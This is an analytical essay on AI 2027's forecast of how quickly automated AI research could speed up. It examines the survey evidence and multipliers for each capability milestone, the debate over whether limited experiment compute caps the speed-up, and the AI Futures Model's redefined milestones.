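Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch. Their combined median for SC to SAR was 0.55 years, against Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3, which put SAR in October 2027. For SAR to SIAR, three of them gave a median of one year, against 0.3. Yet they estimated that people alone would need 11.5 years for that step, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 19. The forecasters' figures imply an average multiplier of about 12, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's imply more than 60. With only three forecasters this is weak evidence, but it suggests that their forecast was longer because they doubted the speed-ups, not because they saw a larger gap.

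Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, doubts that AI's abilities will even out as the ladder requires. AI can be excellent at programming puzzles and poor at messier work. Lifland replied that large coding projects already require fuzzy judgment, such as deciding how to approach the work or noticing that an approach is failing, and that AI that learns this judgment for coding will be able to use it elsewhere. If Lifland is wrong, the first and last gaps both get longer.

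Newman's objection is strongest for the last gap, because an ASI has to surpass biologists and business strategists as well as programmers. Newman points to Waymo, which has spent many years improving its self-driving cars by observing them on real roads. In 2024 the company discovered that its cars honked at one another incessantly when parked together at night beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, a problem that apparently nobody had foreseen. OpenBrain's AI does not have time to learn from this kind of real-world experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of an SIAR's skill to transfer to other fields, and allow only half a jump for extending it to every cognitive task. On their central figures that is about 17 human years, which takes less than a month at a multiplier of 250 or more. An AI could do a great deal of reading and simulation in a month, but it could not find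 out whether a business strategy works or how a drug affects patients over a year.

The Second Thoughts post also questions the first multiplier. Because progress depends on chips and data as well as people, automating 80% of the work in AI research would speed it up by much less than a factor of five, unless AI also helped choose better experiments. As Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, an AI with excellent research taste would escape this limit, but that only helps from SAR upward. An SC may have no better taste than OpenBrain's weaker scientists, so most of its fivefold speed-up must come from what people can do with the same chips once coding is fast and almost free.

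## How AI 2027 estimated the speed-up at each milestone

### From 100 times faster coding to five times faster research

A superhuman coder (SC) has the skill of the company's best coder, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that together these make coding about 100 times faster, so that it takes almost no time compared with the rest of the work. The SC does little to shorten the time people spend waiting for experiments to run, discussing the results and deciding what to try next.

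Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* said that planning takes a fairly small part of a project's time, and coding and debugging a much larger part, so faster coding frees up a lot of time. But even if coding filled two thirds of everyone's week, eliminating it would only triple the pace of research, and only if the company had enough chips for three times as many experiments. To reach a fivefold speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways nearly effortless coding could help a company learn more from the chips it already has, and guess a range for each.

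| Effect | What changes | Guessed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The most important project can use all the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Staff find cheaper versions of their tests | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Fewer runs fail because of bugs or continue for too long | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | One run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
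| Lost diversity | Copies of one model share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritization contributes the most. Suppose a company's top team normally gets 20% of the chips. If it got all of them today, it would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit mostly idle while the team wrote its next experiment. An SC can have the next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one ends, so the team could use all the chips to work nearly five times as fast.

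But the other teams have to stop in the meantime. Five projects that each need five months on a fifth of the chips take five months in total, whether the company runs them side by side or one after another on all the chips. The company gains only if later projects build on the results of earlier ones, or if it drops the least important projects. Both are plausible, but the size of the gain is hard to estimate. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with AI company researchers, estimates of the gain from better allocation of staff and chips ranged from 5% to a factor of 100.

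Smaller experiments use fewer chips, and when code takes little effort to write, a company can also shift toward research that needs few chips, such as building elaborate software around a model. Some ideas can't be tested in small experiments, though. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that training on human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3.

Superhuman coders could reduce waste by checking every experiment for bugs beforehand, then watching it and stopping it as soon as the outcome is clear. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

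Multiplying the factors gives a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10 if the errors in the five guesses are independent. The same two people made all five guesses, so the errors could easily all be in the same direction, in which case the result can be anywhere from 1.9 to 18.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered factors they had left out. A superhuman coder could build richer training environments and would help a little with choosing experiments, but the time people need to think and plan might hold up research sooner than expected. They settled on a speed-up of 5x, which they called "just a guess".

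### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also chooses the experiments and interprets the results, so no part of the research has to wait for a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated its multiplier in three ways and settled on 25.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown into factors | SC's 5, times seven further factors | 417 (130 to 1,900) |
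| Chain of survey answers | 7 × 3 × 2.5 × about 0.5 | 26 (8 to 139) |
| Direct survey | 5 × 2 × 2.5 | 24 (5 to 112) |

Five of the seven further factors in the breakdown resemble those on the SC's list. The other two are for research taste. One is a factor of 2 to 8 because many more AIs are thinking about which experiments to run, and the other is a factor of 1.5 to 5 because the AIs think about this better. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the product, 417, was too high, so they relied on the surveys instead.

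Overlap between the factors probably explains part of the excess. If AI catches a bug before a run starts, there is less to gain from stopping bad runs early, but multiplying the factors counts both gains in full. In Forethought's interviews, too, the researchers' estimates for separate factors multiply to about 14 on average, while their direct estimates of the overall speed-up average about 5.

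The implausible SAR result also casts doubt on the SC's multiplier, because both come from the same kind of multiplication. If the SC's 5.8 is too high by the same ratio as the SAR's multiplier, the SC speeds up software progress only about twofold. The ratio may be smaller for the SC, since its factors are fewer and smaller. Kokotajlo and Lifland did count the SAR result as a reason to lower the SC's multiplier, but they lowered it only slightly, from 5.8 to 5.

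The chain of survey answers starts with an imaginary company that has replaced each employee with a digital copy working 30 times as fast. With unlimited chips, research might go 30 times as fast. With the same chips as before, each researcher has only a thirtieth of the computing power per day of work. In a small Slack poll, the median answer was that research would go 60% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because they thought frontier AI research needs more computing power than the respondents' own work. Extrapolating from a tenth to a thirtieth, they got 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

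Three adjustments turn this company into one run by SARs:

- **More workers:** There are 30 SARs for every researcher the company would otherwise have. They can put more thought into the design of each experiment, argue about when to stop it, and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a factor of 3, with a range from 1.5 to 6.
- **Better workers:** Every SAR is as good as the best human researcher. Eight friends of the forecasters who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind had estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6.25. A real company already has some excellent people, so the forecasters assumed that going from its actual staff to all-best staff covers half of that gap on a log scale, which is a factor of 2.5 (√6.25).
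- **Less variety:** The SARs are mostly copies of one another. The forecasters "wildly guess" that this cuts progress to somewhere between about a quarter and 95% of what it would otherwise be, or roughly half.

The result is 26. Lifland would have raised the initial 7 to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, which would make the final figure about 37. Kokotajlo preferred to leave the initial figure at 7.

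The direct survey needs fewer steps. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One researcher expected three years of AI progress to take two years, a speed-up of 1.5. Another expected 60 years of progress in three years, a speed-up of 20. The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speed-up would fade. One expected tenfold acceleration over the first three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth, while another expected threefold at first and five- to tenfold over ten years' worth.

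Kokotajlo and Lifland summarized the answers as a speed-up of about 5. The question covered all AI progress, but they attribute about half of that progress to larger training runs, which the AI copies would not speed up, so they doubled the figure to about 10. Multiplying by 2.5 for better workers gives 25, and their simulation gives 24. The doubling depends on how much progress comes from software. If the share is two thirds, as Redwood Research later assumed, an overall speed-up of 5 means software progress is 7 times as fast, and the final figure is about 17.

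### Why the two survey estimates agree

Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the two survey-based estimates more than the breakdown and were surprised that the two were so close. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. If the true factor is 1.5, both estimates drop to about 15 and still agree, so their agreement can't confirm the factor of 2.5.

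The remaining inputs come from different people, but they agree less closely. As an intermediate step, both calculations use the same imaginary company, where each employee has 30 copies working 30 times as fast. The chain implies that software progress there is 7 × 3 = 21 times as fast as normal, while the direct survey implies that it is 5 × 2 = 10 times as fast.

Applying the penalty for lost variety to both estimates would close this gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland used it to halve the chain's result but did not apply it to the direct survey. It arguably should apply there too, because the interviewees were imagining copies of all their different colleagues, not thousands of copies of one model. That would lower the survey's estimate from 24 to about 12.

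A multiplier of 12 is still a very large speed-up, but it would delay every later step. The multipliers for the two higher milestones are multiples of the SAR's, so they would also halve. Going from SC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would then take about eighteen months instead of ten.

### Who answered the surveys

| Respondents | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users (185) | How much faster would your research go with ten times the computing power? | 1.2 to 2 times as fast |
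| AI safety researchers on Slack (6 answers) | How fast would it go with a tenth of the computing power? | 60% as fast |
| Forecasters' friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (8) | How much faster would research go if all staff were as good as the best, compared with the median? | 6.25 times as fast |
| Current or former staff of leading AI companies (5) | How much faster would AI progress be with 30 copies of each colleague at 30 times the speed? | About 5 times as fast |

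The Twitter poll is by far the largest, but it served mainly as a comparison because its respondents were asked about having more computing power, and the calculation requires the effect of having less. The Slack group expected a gain of only 18% from ten times the computing power, less than the Twitter group did, which suggested that the Slack members' work required unusually little computing power.

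The 60% figure therefore comes entirely from six answers in five Slack replies, one of which gave separate answers for theory and experiments. The answers ranged from 20% as fast to no slowdown. In the chain calculation, the 7 would change to about 3 with the lowest answer and to 30 with the highest.

The survey of friends matters most because it affects every multiplier above the SC's. It measured impressions, since respondents had to estimate how much faster a company full of their best colleagues would be, and nobody has ever been able to observe such a company. Before seeing the answers, the forecasters guessed 4. With that value, the factor for better workers would be 2 instead of 2.5, and both SAR estimates would be about 20.

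Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and warns that their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress. Even with a random sample of five, the typical researcher's view could plausibly lie anywhere between the lowest and highest answers, here 1.5 and 20.

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, describes its evidence modestly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some of it came from "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities", and some from asking researchers how much faster they would go with AI help and the same chips. They "mostly said somewhat faster". His modesty seems about right. The surveys are decent evidence that people in the field don't expect 900 times the labor to bring close to 900 times the progress, and that most still expect a substantial speed-up. But the surveys are far too small to distinguish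 a multiplier of 10 from one of 50.

### Beyond the best human researcher

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked their friends how much of that gap comes from research taste alone, and the median answer was a factor of 3.25. They used this figure instead of 6.25 because an SAR already has as much fast engineering as it can use, so better engineering would add little. Applying this factor twice gives 10.6, which they rounded to 10 and multiplied by the SAR's speed-up of 25 to get 250.

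For ASI, AI 2027 started with another 1.25 tenfold jumps, a factor of about 18, which would give a multiplier of more than 4,000. It then reduced the factor to 8 to account for expected diminishing returns as AI approaches the limits of what is possible. This gives a multiplier of 250 × 8, or 2,000.

Squaring the survey answer magnifies any error in it. The SIAR's multiplier is 100 if the best researchers' taste is worth twice the median researcher's, and 625 if it is worth five times the median's.

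Better research taste can keep speeding up research after better coding stops helping because, as Lifland defined taste on AXRP, a researcher with five times as much of it learns five times as much from the same chips. But we can't tell from this definition how far an AI's taste could exceed a human's. For the speed-up to rise from 25 to 2,000, ASI must learn as much from one experiment as an AI with the best human researcher's taste learns from 80.

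Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is even more room than this, with at least a thousandfold difference between the best people and the limits of intelligence. They start from the differences among people. The best researchers at a frontier company have about three times the taste of the median researcher there, who probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Most people can't do AI research at all. They see no sign that these differences shrink toward the top, as would happen if the best researchers were approaching a limit.

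Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about charisma on Astral Codex Ten. If human running speed had a hard limit of 15 miles per hour, many good runners would reach it and nobody would stand out. Usain Bolt does stand out, which suggests that the record depends on the size of the population and not on a hard limit. Alexander argues that Bill Clinton's charisma is just as unlikely to be the maximum possible.

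Estimating how far the limit lies above human ability is harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that the unknown part of a range is often about as large as the known part, just as a pyramid that has stood for millennia will probably stand for millennia more. They guess that a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researchers, which is roughly the SIAR's level. AI could go further, since designers can change a model's size, architecture and learning method, which nobody can do with a brain. Kokotajlo and Lifland call all this highly speculative.

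The argument from outliers is good evidence that the best people are not exactly at the limit of research taste, but much weaker evidence of how far below it they are. Light travels more than ten million times as fast as Bolt, but legs can't get anywhere near that speed, and research taste may also have a practical limit far below the theoretical one. In the thought experiment with many Earths, if taste follows a bell curve, a thousand times as many people would put the best of them only about one standard deviation further out, and a million times as many would add about two. Taste would have to rise very steeply at the top for that to make it ten times better. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe it does, but their evidence is mainly the survey of eight friends, their observations of researchers at AI companies, and the very high salaries of the best ones.

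Luck and noise could also limit how good people can get at selecting experiments. One researcher told Forethought that many people are already excellent at it, and that noise in the results restricts further improvement. Others thought a few experiments account for most of the value, which would leave much more to gain from picking well. Asked about AI copies with no more talent than their human originals but more time to design experiments, two researchers expected the experimental work to go 10–15% faster and two expected it to go two to five times as fast.

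A low limit on the multiplier would make the forecast considerably longer. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians, getting from SAR to ASI would take 114 years of human research. With their rising multipliers, this takes less than six months, but if the multiplier stayed at 25, it would take about four and a half years.

AI 2027 has the multiplier rise to 1,000,000 by 2035 in its story, but says that little effort went into that number and that the plot would be much the same if the multiplier leveled off at 1,000. The definition starts to fail at such high values because it compares AI with what people would achieve unaided, and there may be discoveries that people would never make, however long they had.

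Nobody has a good way to measure research taste, even in people. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers judge research proposals written by an AI model. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments they were very confident about. If experienced researchers agree so little, it is hard to put much faith in eight people's estimates of how much better their best colleagues' research taste is.

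The proposals compared may have been too similar in quality, and nobody ran the experiments to find out who was right. A researcher with exceptional taste might disagree with everyone else and turn out to be correct.

There is even less evidence about AI's taste. On the clearest pairs in Baig and colleagues' test, human experts matched the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Lifland said on AXRP that hardly anyone has studied, at least publicly, how quickly AI's taste improves as its general capabilities grow. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the takeoff forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, whose median takeoff is slower mainly because it assumes that taste improves more slowly.

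## 2025 to 2026: does computing power for experiments cap the speed-up?

On AI 2027's ladder, software progress rises from 5 to 2,000 times the human pace while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Critics think the limited supply of chips would stop this increase early, because researchers have to test their ideas and a training run takes just as long however capable its designer is.

### Amdahl's law and better experiments

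The simplest version of the objection is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part used to take. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If coding is half the work and becomes instant, research at most doubles. If AI speeds up everything except one task that takes 10% of researchers' time, such as gathering data from people, research goes at most ten times as fast. AI 2027's multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would then be out of reach.

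Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law limits how fast a company completes its tasks, not how much it learns from them, so an AI that picks better experiments can avoid this limit. They also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data that now has to come from people.

The logic is right, but better choices help only if there are better experiments to choose. Suppose one in ten of a company's experiments leads to an improvement, and the improvements are about equally valuable. Perfect foresight about which ones will work would then make progress only ten times as fast. To go further, the AI has to think of experiments that nobody at the company would have proposed. AI 2027 relies heavily on such experiments, since its artificial superintelligence has to learn 80 times as much from each experiment as the SAR does.

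### How far labor can replace chips

Economists study limits like this with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. A taxi company with ten cars gains little from a hundredth driver, because cars and drivers work only together. A company that can heat its offices with either gas or electricity can use more of one and less of the other. AI research presumably falls somewhere in between, and a common formula covers the whole range:

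*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labor and *Y* is the pace of software progress, all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) is 1 if *K* and *L* are fully interchangeable and falls as they become less so. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, or σ is below 1, a fixed *K* caps *Y*.

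| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labor | Pace with 1,000× labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 5.5 | 500 | No ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, from a study of US manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times.

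Almost all of that range puts the ceiling below at least one of the ladder's multipliers. At −0.4 the speed-up would stop just above the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. At −0.2 the ceiling is above the SAR's 25 but below the next milestone's 250. Reaching 2,000 requires a ρ above about −0.09. Kokotajlo and Lifland could answer that research taste isn't just more labor. An AI that learns twice as much from every chip has in effect doubled *K*, which also doubles the ceiling. So part of the dispute is whether a smarter researcher counts as more *L* or as more *K*, and manufacturing data can't settle that.

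The ceilings also depend on the formula's equal weights, which Davidson assumed for simplicity. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put computing power at about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. If computing power gets that weight, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 to less than 8.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* challenges the calculation by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a typical AI company employee. If Bob applied the same formula to his world at −0.2, he would conclude that billions of superintelligences could progress at most 32 times as fast as he does, which is hard to believe. The ceiling therefore means little unless we know how scarce chips already are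 relative to people.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. There are good reasons to distrust the borrowed manufacturing estimates. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, and the forecast extrapolates them over many factors of ten. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Substitution also gets easier over long periods, as companies find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of, and fast AIs might reorganize their research in weeks. Davidson also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, but he bases this partly on talks with AI researchers and partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, so it isn't independent support for their forecast. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips.

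### The same data, two opposite answers

Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, not chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments grows along with the amount of research labor. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the company's largest models are informative, and that those models keep growing.

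Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both ways of counting on 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labor and computing power can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. The elasticity σ measures this response as the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation.

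Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. When they measured raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labor substitutes well for chips. With equal weights on the two inputs, a thousand times the labor would make progress about 330 times as fast. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, their estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

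The two estimates differ because the price of computation fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as the largest models grew. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This probably means that they were using it in place of labor if the relevant price is the falling one, but that they couldn't do without it if the relevant price is the rising one.

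The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates would hold. But the assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

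Davidson believes the number of near-frontier experiments fell a lot over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is a strong argument against a σ near zero, but a weaker one against moderate dependence, since the number of researchers grew at the same time. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, he accepted that the ratio of labor to raw computing power has already changed by factors of ten without either becoming a hard bottleneck, though he found this less convincing when applied to near-frontier experiments.

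There is some direct evidence that the size of experiments matters. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check, so a team confined to small experiments would tend to miss them. A commenter on the post adds that chips matter more once AI does the research, because they then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. The commenter guesses that having a fifth of the chips would slow today's algorithmic progress to about half its speed, and fully automated research to less than a third.

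### Returns to research with and without more chips

Even with no ceiling, progress accelerates only if *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1. Davidson's estimates of 2 and later 1.2 are above 1 but well below the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses imply. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures have total research effort growing by half, or 0.6 doublings, between an automated median researcher and the SAR. They equate that gap in ability with roughly a fivefold gain in progress, or 2.3 doublings, so *r* is 2.3 divided by 0.6, or about 4.

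Most of the disagreement is about how to count new capabilities. Suppose a new training method can match last year's model with a tenth of the computing power, but last year's method would need a thousand times the computing power to match this year's model. Davidson roughly uses the first comparison, which gives a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings. The second gives a thousandfold improvement, or 10 doublings, and makes *r* three times as high. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer the second, but nobody can afford to measure it by running old methods with a thousand times the computing power.

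Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from numbers of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out values below 1. They also estimated it from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. OpenAI's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field roughly tripled. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, *r* is just under 1.

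That figure applies when computing power and labor grow together. With chips fixed, only labor, a third of the inputs, can grow, which cuts *r* to about 0.3. This calculation sets ρ to 0, which means there is no ceiling. So even a mild dependence on chips can keep software progress from accelerating.

Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these numbers. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which probably grows more slowly than the company does, and counting it would raise *r*. The standard model comes from studies of whole economies that grow a few percent a year. It also treats better AI mostly as more AI, but they point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little.

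### Forecasters on a threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, in a pilot study published in August 2025. The participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

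Effective compute includes growth in training compute, so the threshold is roughly the pace AI 2027 expects from a superhuman coder. If half of progress comes from software and that half goes five times as fast, overall progress triples (½ × 5 + ½ × 1). So most of the forecasters thought even the first milestone's speed-up was unlikely to arrive and last two years by then. But some of their doubt may have been about when the AI would arrive rather than what it could do with a fixed number of chips.

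The conditional forecasts give a little evidence on this. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects by 2027, the two groups' medians were 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, while the experts hardly changed theirs. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, however, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. So the experts' forecasts, at least, seem to reflect doubt that doing well on month-long projects amounts to automating research more than belief in a hard limit from chips.

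Both groups thought that growth in computing power itself was unlikely to accelerate much, and that a speed-up would most likely come from improvements made after a model's main training run. The medians are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some seem to have understood the question differently. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science.

### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

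Nine economists took up the problem again in a paper first issued in July 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't ask how high the multiplier can go. They ask whether progress would keep getting faster if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, and call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In their simplest calibrated model it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

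- the return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research inputs;
- the proportional gain in research effort from each extra unit of AI capability;
- the gain in capability from each proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because efficiency and inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on that index. To keep the loop going, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, so that 0.065 points raise it by about 1%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

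The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 was real and applied to all research effort, that is only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold or tenfold gain. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for labor uplift gives less than 3% per point.

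This result is sensitive to its assumptions, though. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points was worth 19%.

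Meeting the condition might speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of Amdahl's law for algorithms. If the resources needed to train a model are the sum of those used by two processes, and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the resources used and progress stalls. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

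They also discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. If that continues, many future algorithms will help only with more training compute, and research on a fixed stock of chips won't be able to replace it. Over longer periods the stock would grow, since better AI earns money that buys more chips. In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming. They can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

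### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies also randomize labor, perhaps using AI labor because people are expensive. A cheaper option they list is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

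A survey about doubling probably wouldn't settle much. Under the formula with equal weights, even ten times the labor makes progress 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy research. With a thousand times the labor, the figures are 4.9 and 32. Testing this would require AI labor. A company would give some randomly chosen teams a thousand times as much as others, keep everyone's experiment compute the same, and check which discoveries still work in full-size training runs. If the teams with more labor went about five times as fast, and another tenfold increase hardly helped, AI 2027's ladder would end near its first milestone. If they went thirty times as fast and kept speeding up with more labor, experiment compute would not be the cap that the critics expect.

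## December 2025 to August 2026: the ladder redrawn around coding and research judgment

AI 2027's forecasters estimated a speed-up multiplier for each milestone and assumed that the number of chips stayed fixed between milestones. They used one method to predict when the superhuman coder would arrive and another for the later milestones. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the speed-up at every point from coding labor, experiment compute and research taste, and lets the supply of chips grow. Some of its inputs come from data, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

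### What a company would rather give up

The superhuman coder (SC) had to match the output of 30 copies of every coder at the company, each as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, this means that AIs running on 5% of the company's chips do as much coding on their own as the human coders would without any AI.

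A manager could answer that question without timing anybody or deciding who the best coder is. AC is also a lower bar than SC. With Lifland's inputs, the December model put AC in late 2030 and SC about a year later.

But the new test is weaker than "full automation of coding", the phrase the AI Futures Project also uses for it, suggests. Suppose a company has 100 weeks of coding to do. An AI finishes 95 weeks' worth almost instantly, but the last 5 weeks' worth is so hard for it that it takes 100 weeks. On its own, the AI takes as long as the human staff would without it, so it just qualifies as an AC. If the staff do the hard part, everything takes 5 weeks. Laying them off would make coding 20 times slower, and so would giving up the AI. An AC can therefore replace a company's engineers while they are still extremely useful to the company.

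The test also no longer includes a speed, so a company that passes it can't infer how fast its research should be going. The test gets easier to pass if the company stops hiring engineers, because the company then has fewer to lose. The SC definition avoided this by counting the staff the company would have had without automation.

| Milestone | Test in the AI Futures Model | Main change from AI 2027 |
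|---|---|---|
| AC | Codes as productively as all the human coders would without AI, on 5% of the company's chips | Replaces SC and drops the 30-fold speed and numbers |
| SAR | Is an AC, and on 1% of the chips supplies as much research taste as the staff would if all were as good as the best | Drops the 30-fold speed and numbers |
| SIAR | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median | Measures the gap in standard deviations |
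| TED-AI | Could do 95% of US remote jobs, at least as well as top experts | New |
| ASI | Could do the same jobs, exceeding the best human by twice the gap between best and median professional | Uses remote jobs as the test |

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone kept its name, but its definition became much easier to meet. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the old SAR had to match 30,000 copies of the company's best researcher working at 30 times human speed. The new SAR only has to match 1,000 copies working at normal speed, so forecasts for the two can't be compared directly.

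Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the first milestone between automated AI research and superintelligence to measure general ability rather than research ability. The AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of remote jobs using half of the country's AI chips, but it doesn't have to do them all at once. The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) uses a hypothetical "median professional", who is the median of everyone who took the SAT if they had all trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would be lower in professions that admit only very able people, because the gap between their median and best members is smaller. The forecasters warn that their conversion from research ability to these general milestones is very rough.

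### Three stages

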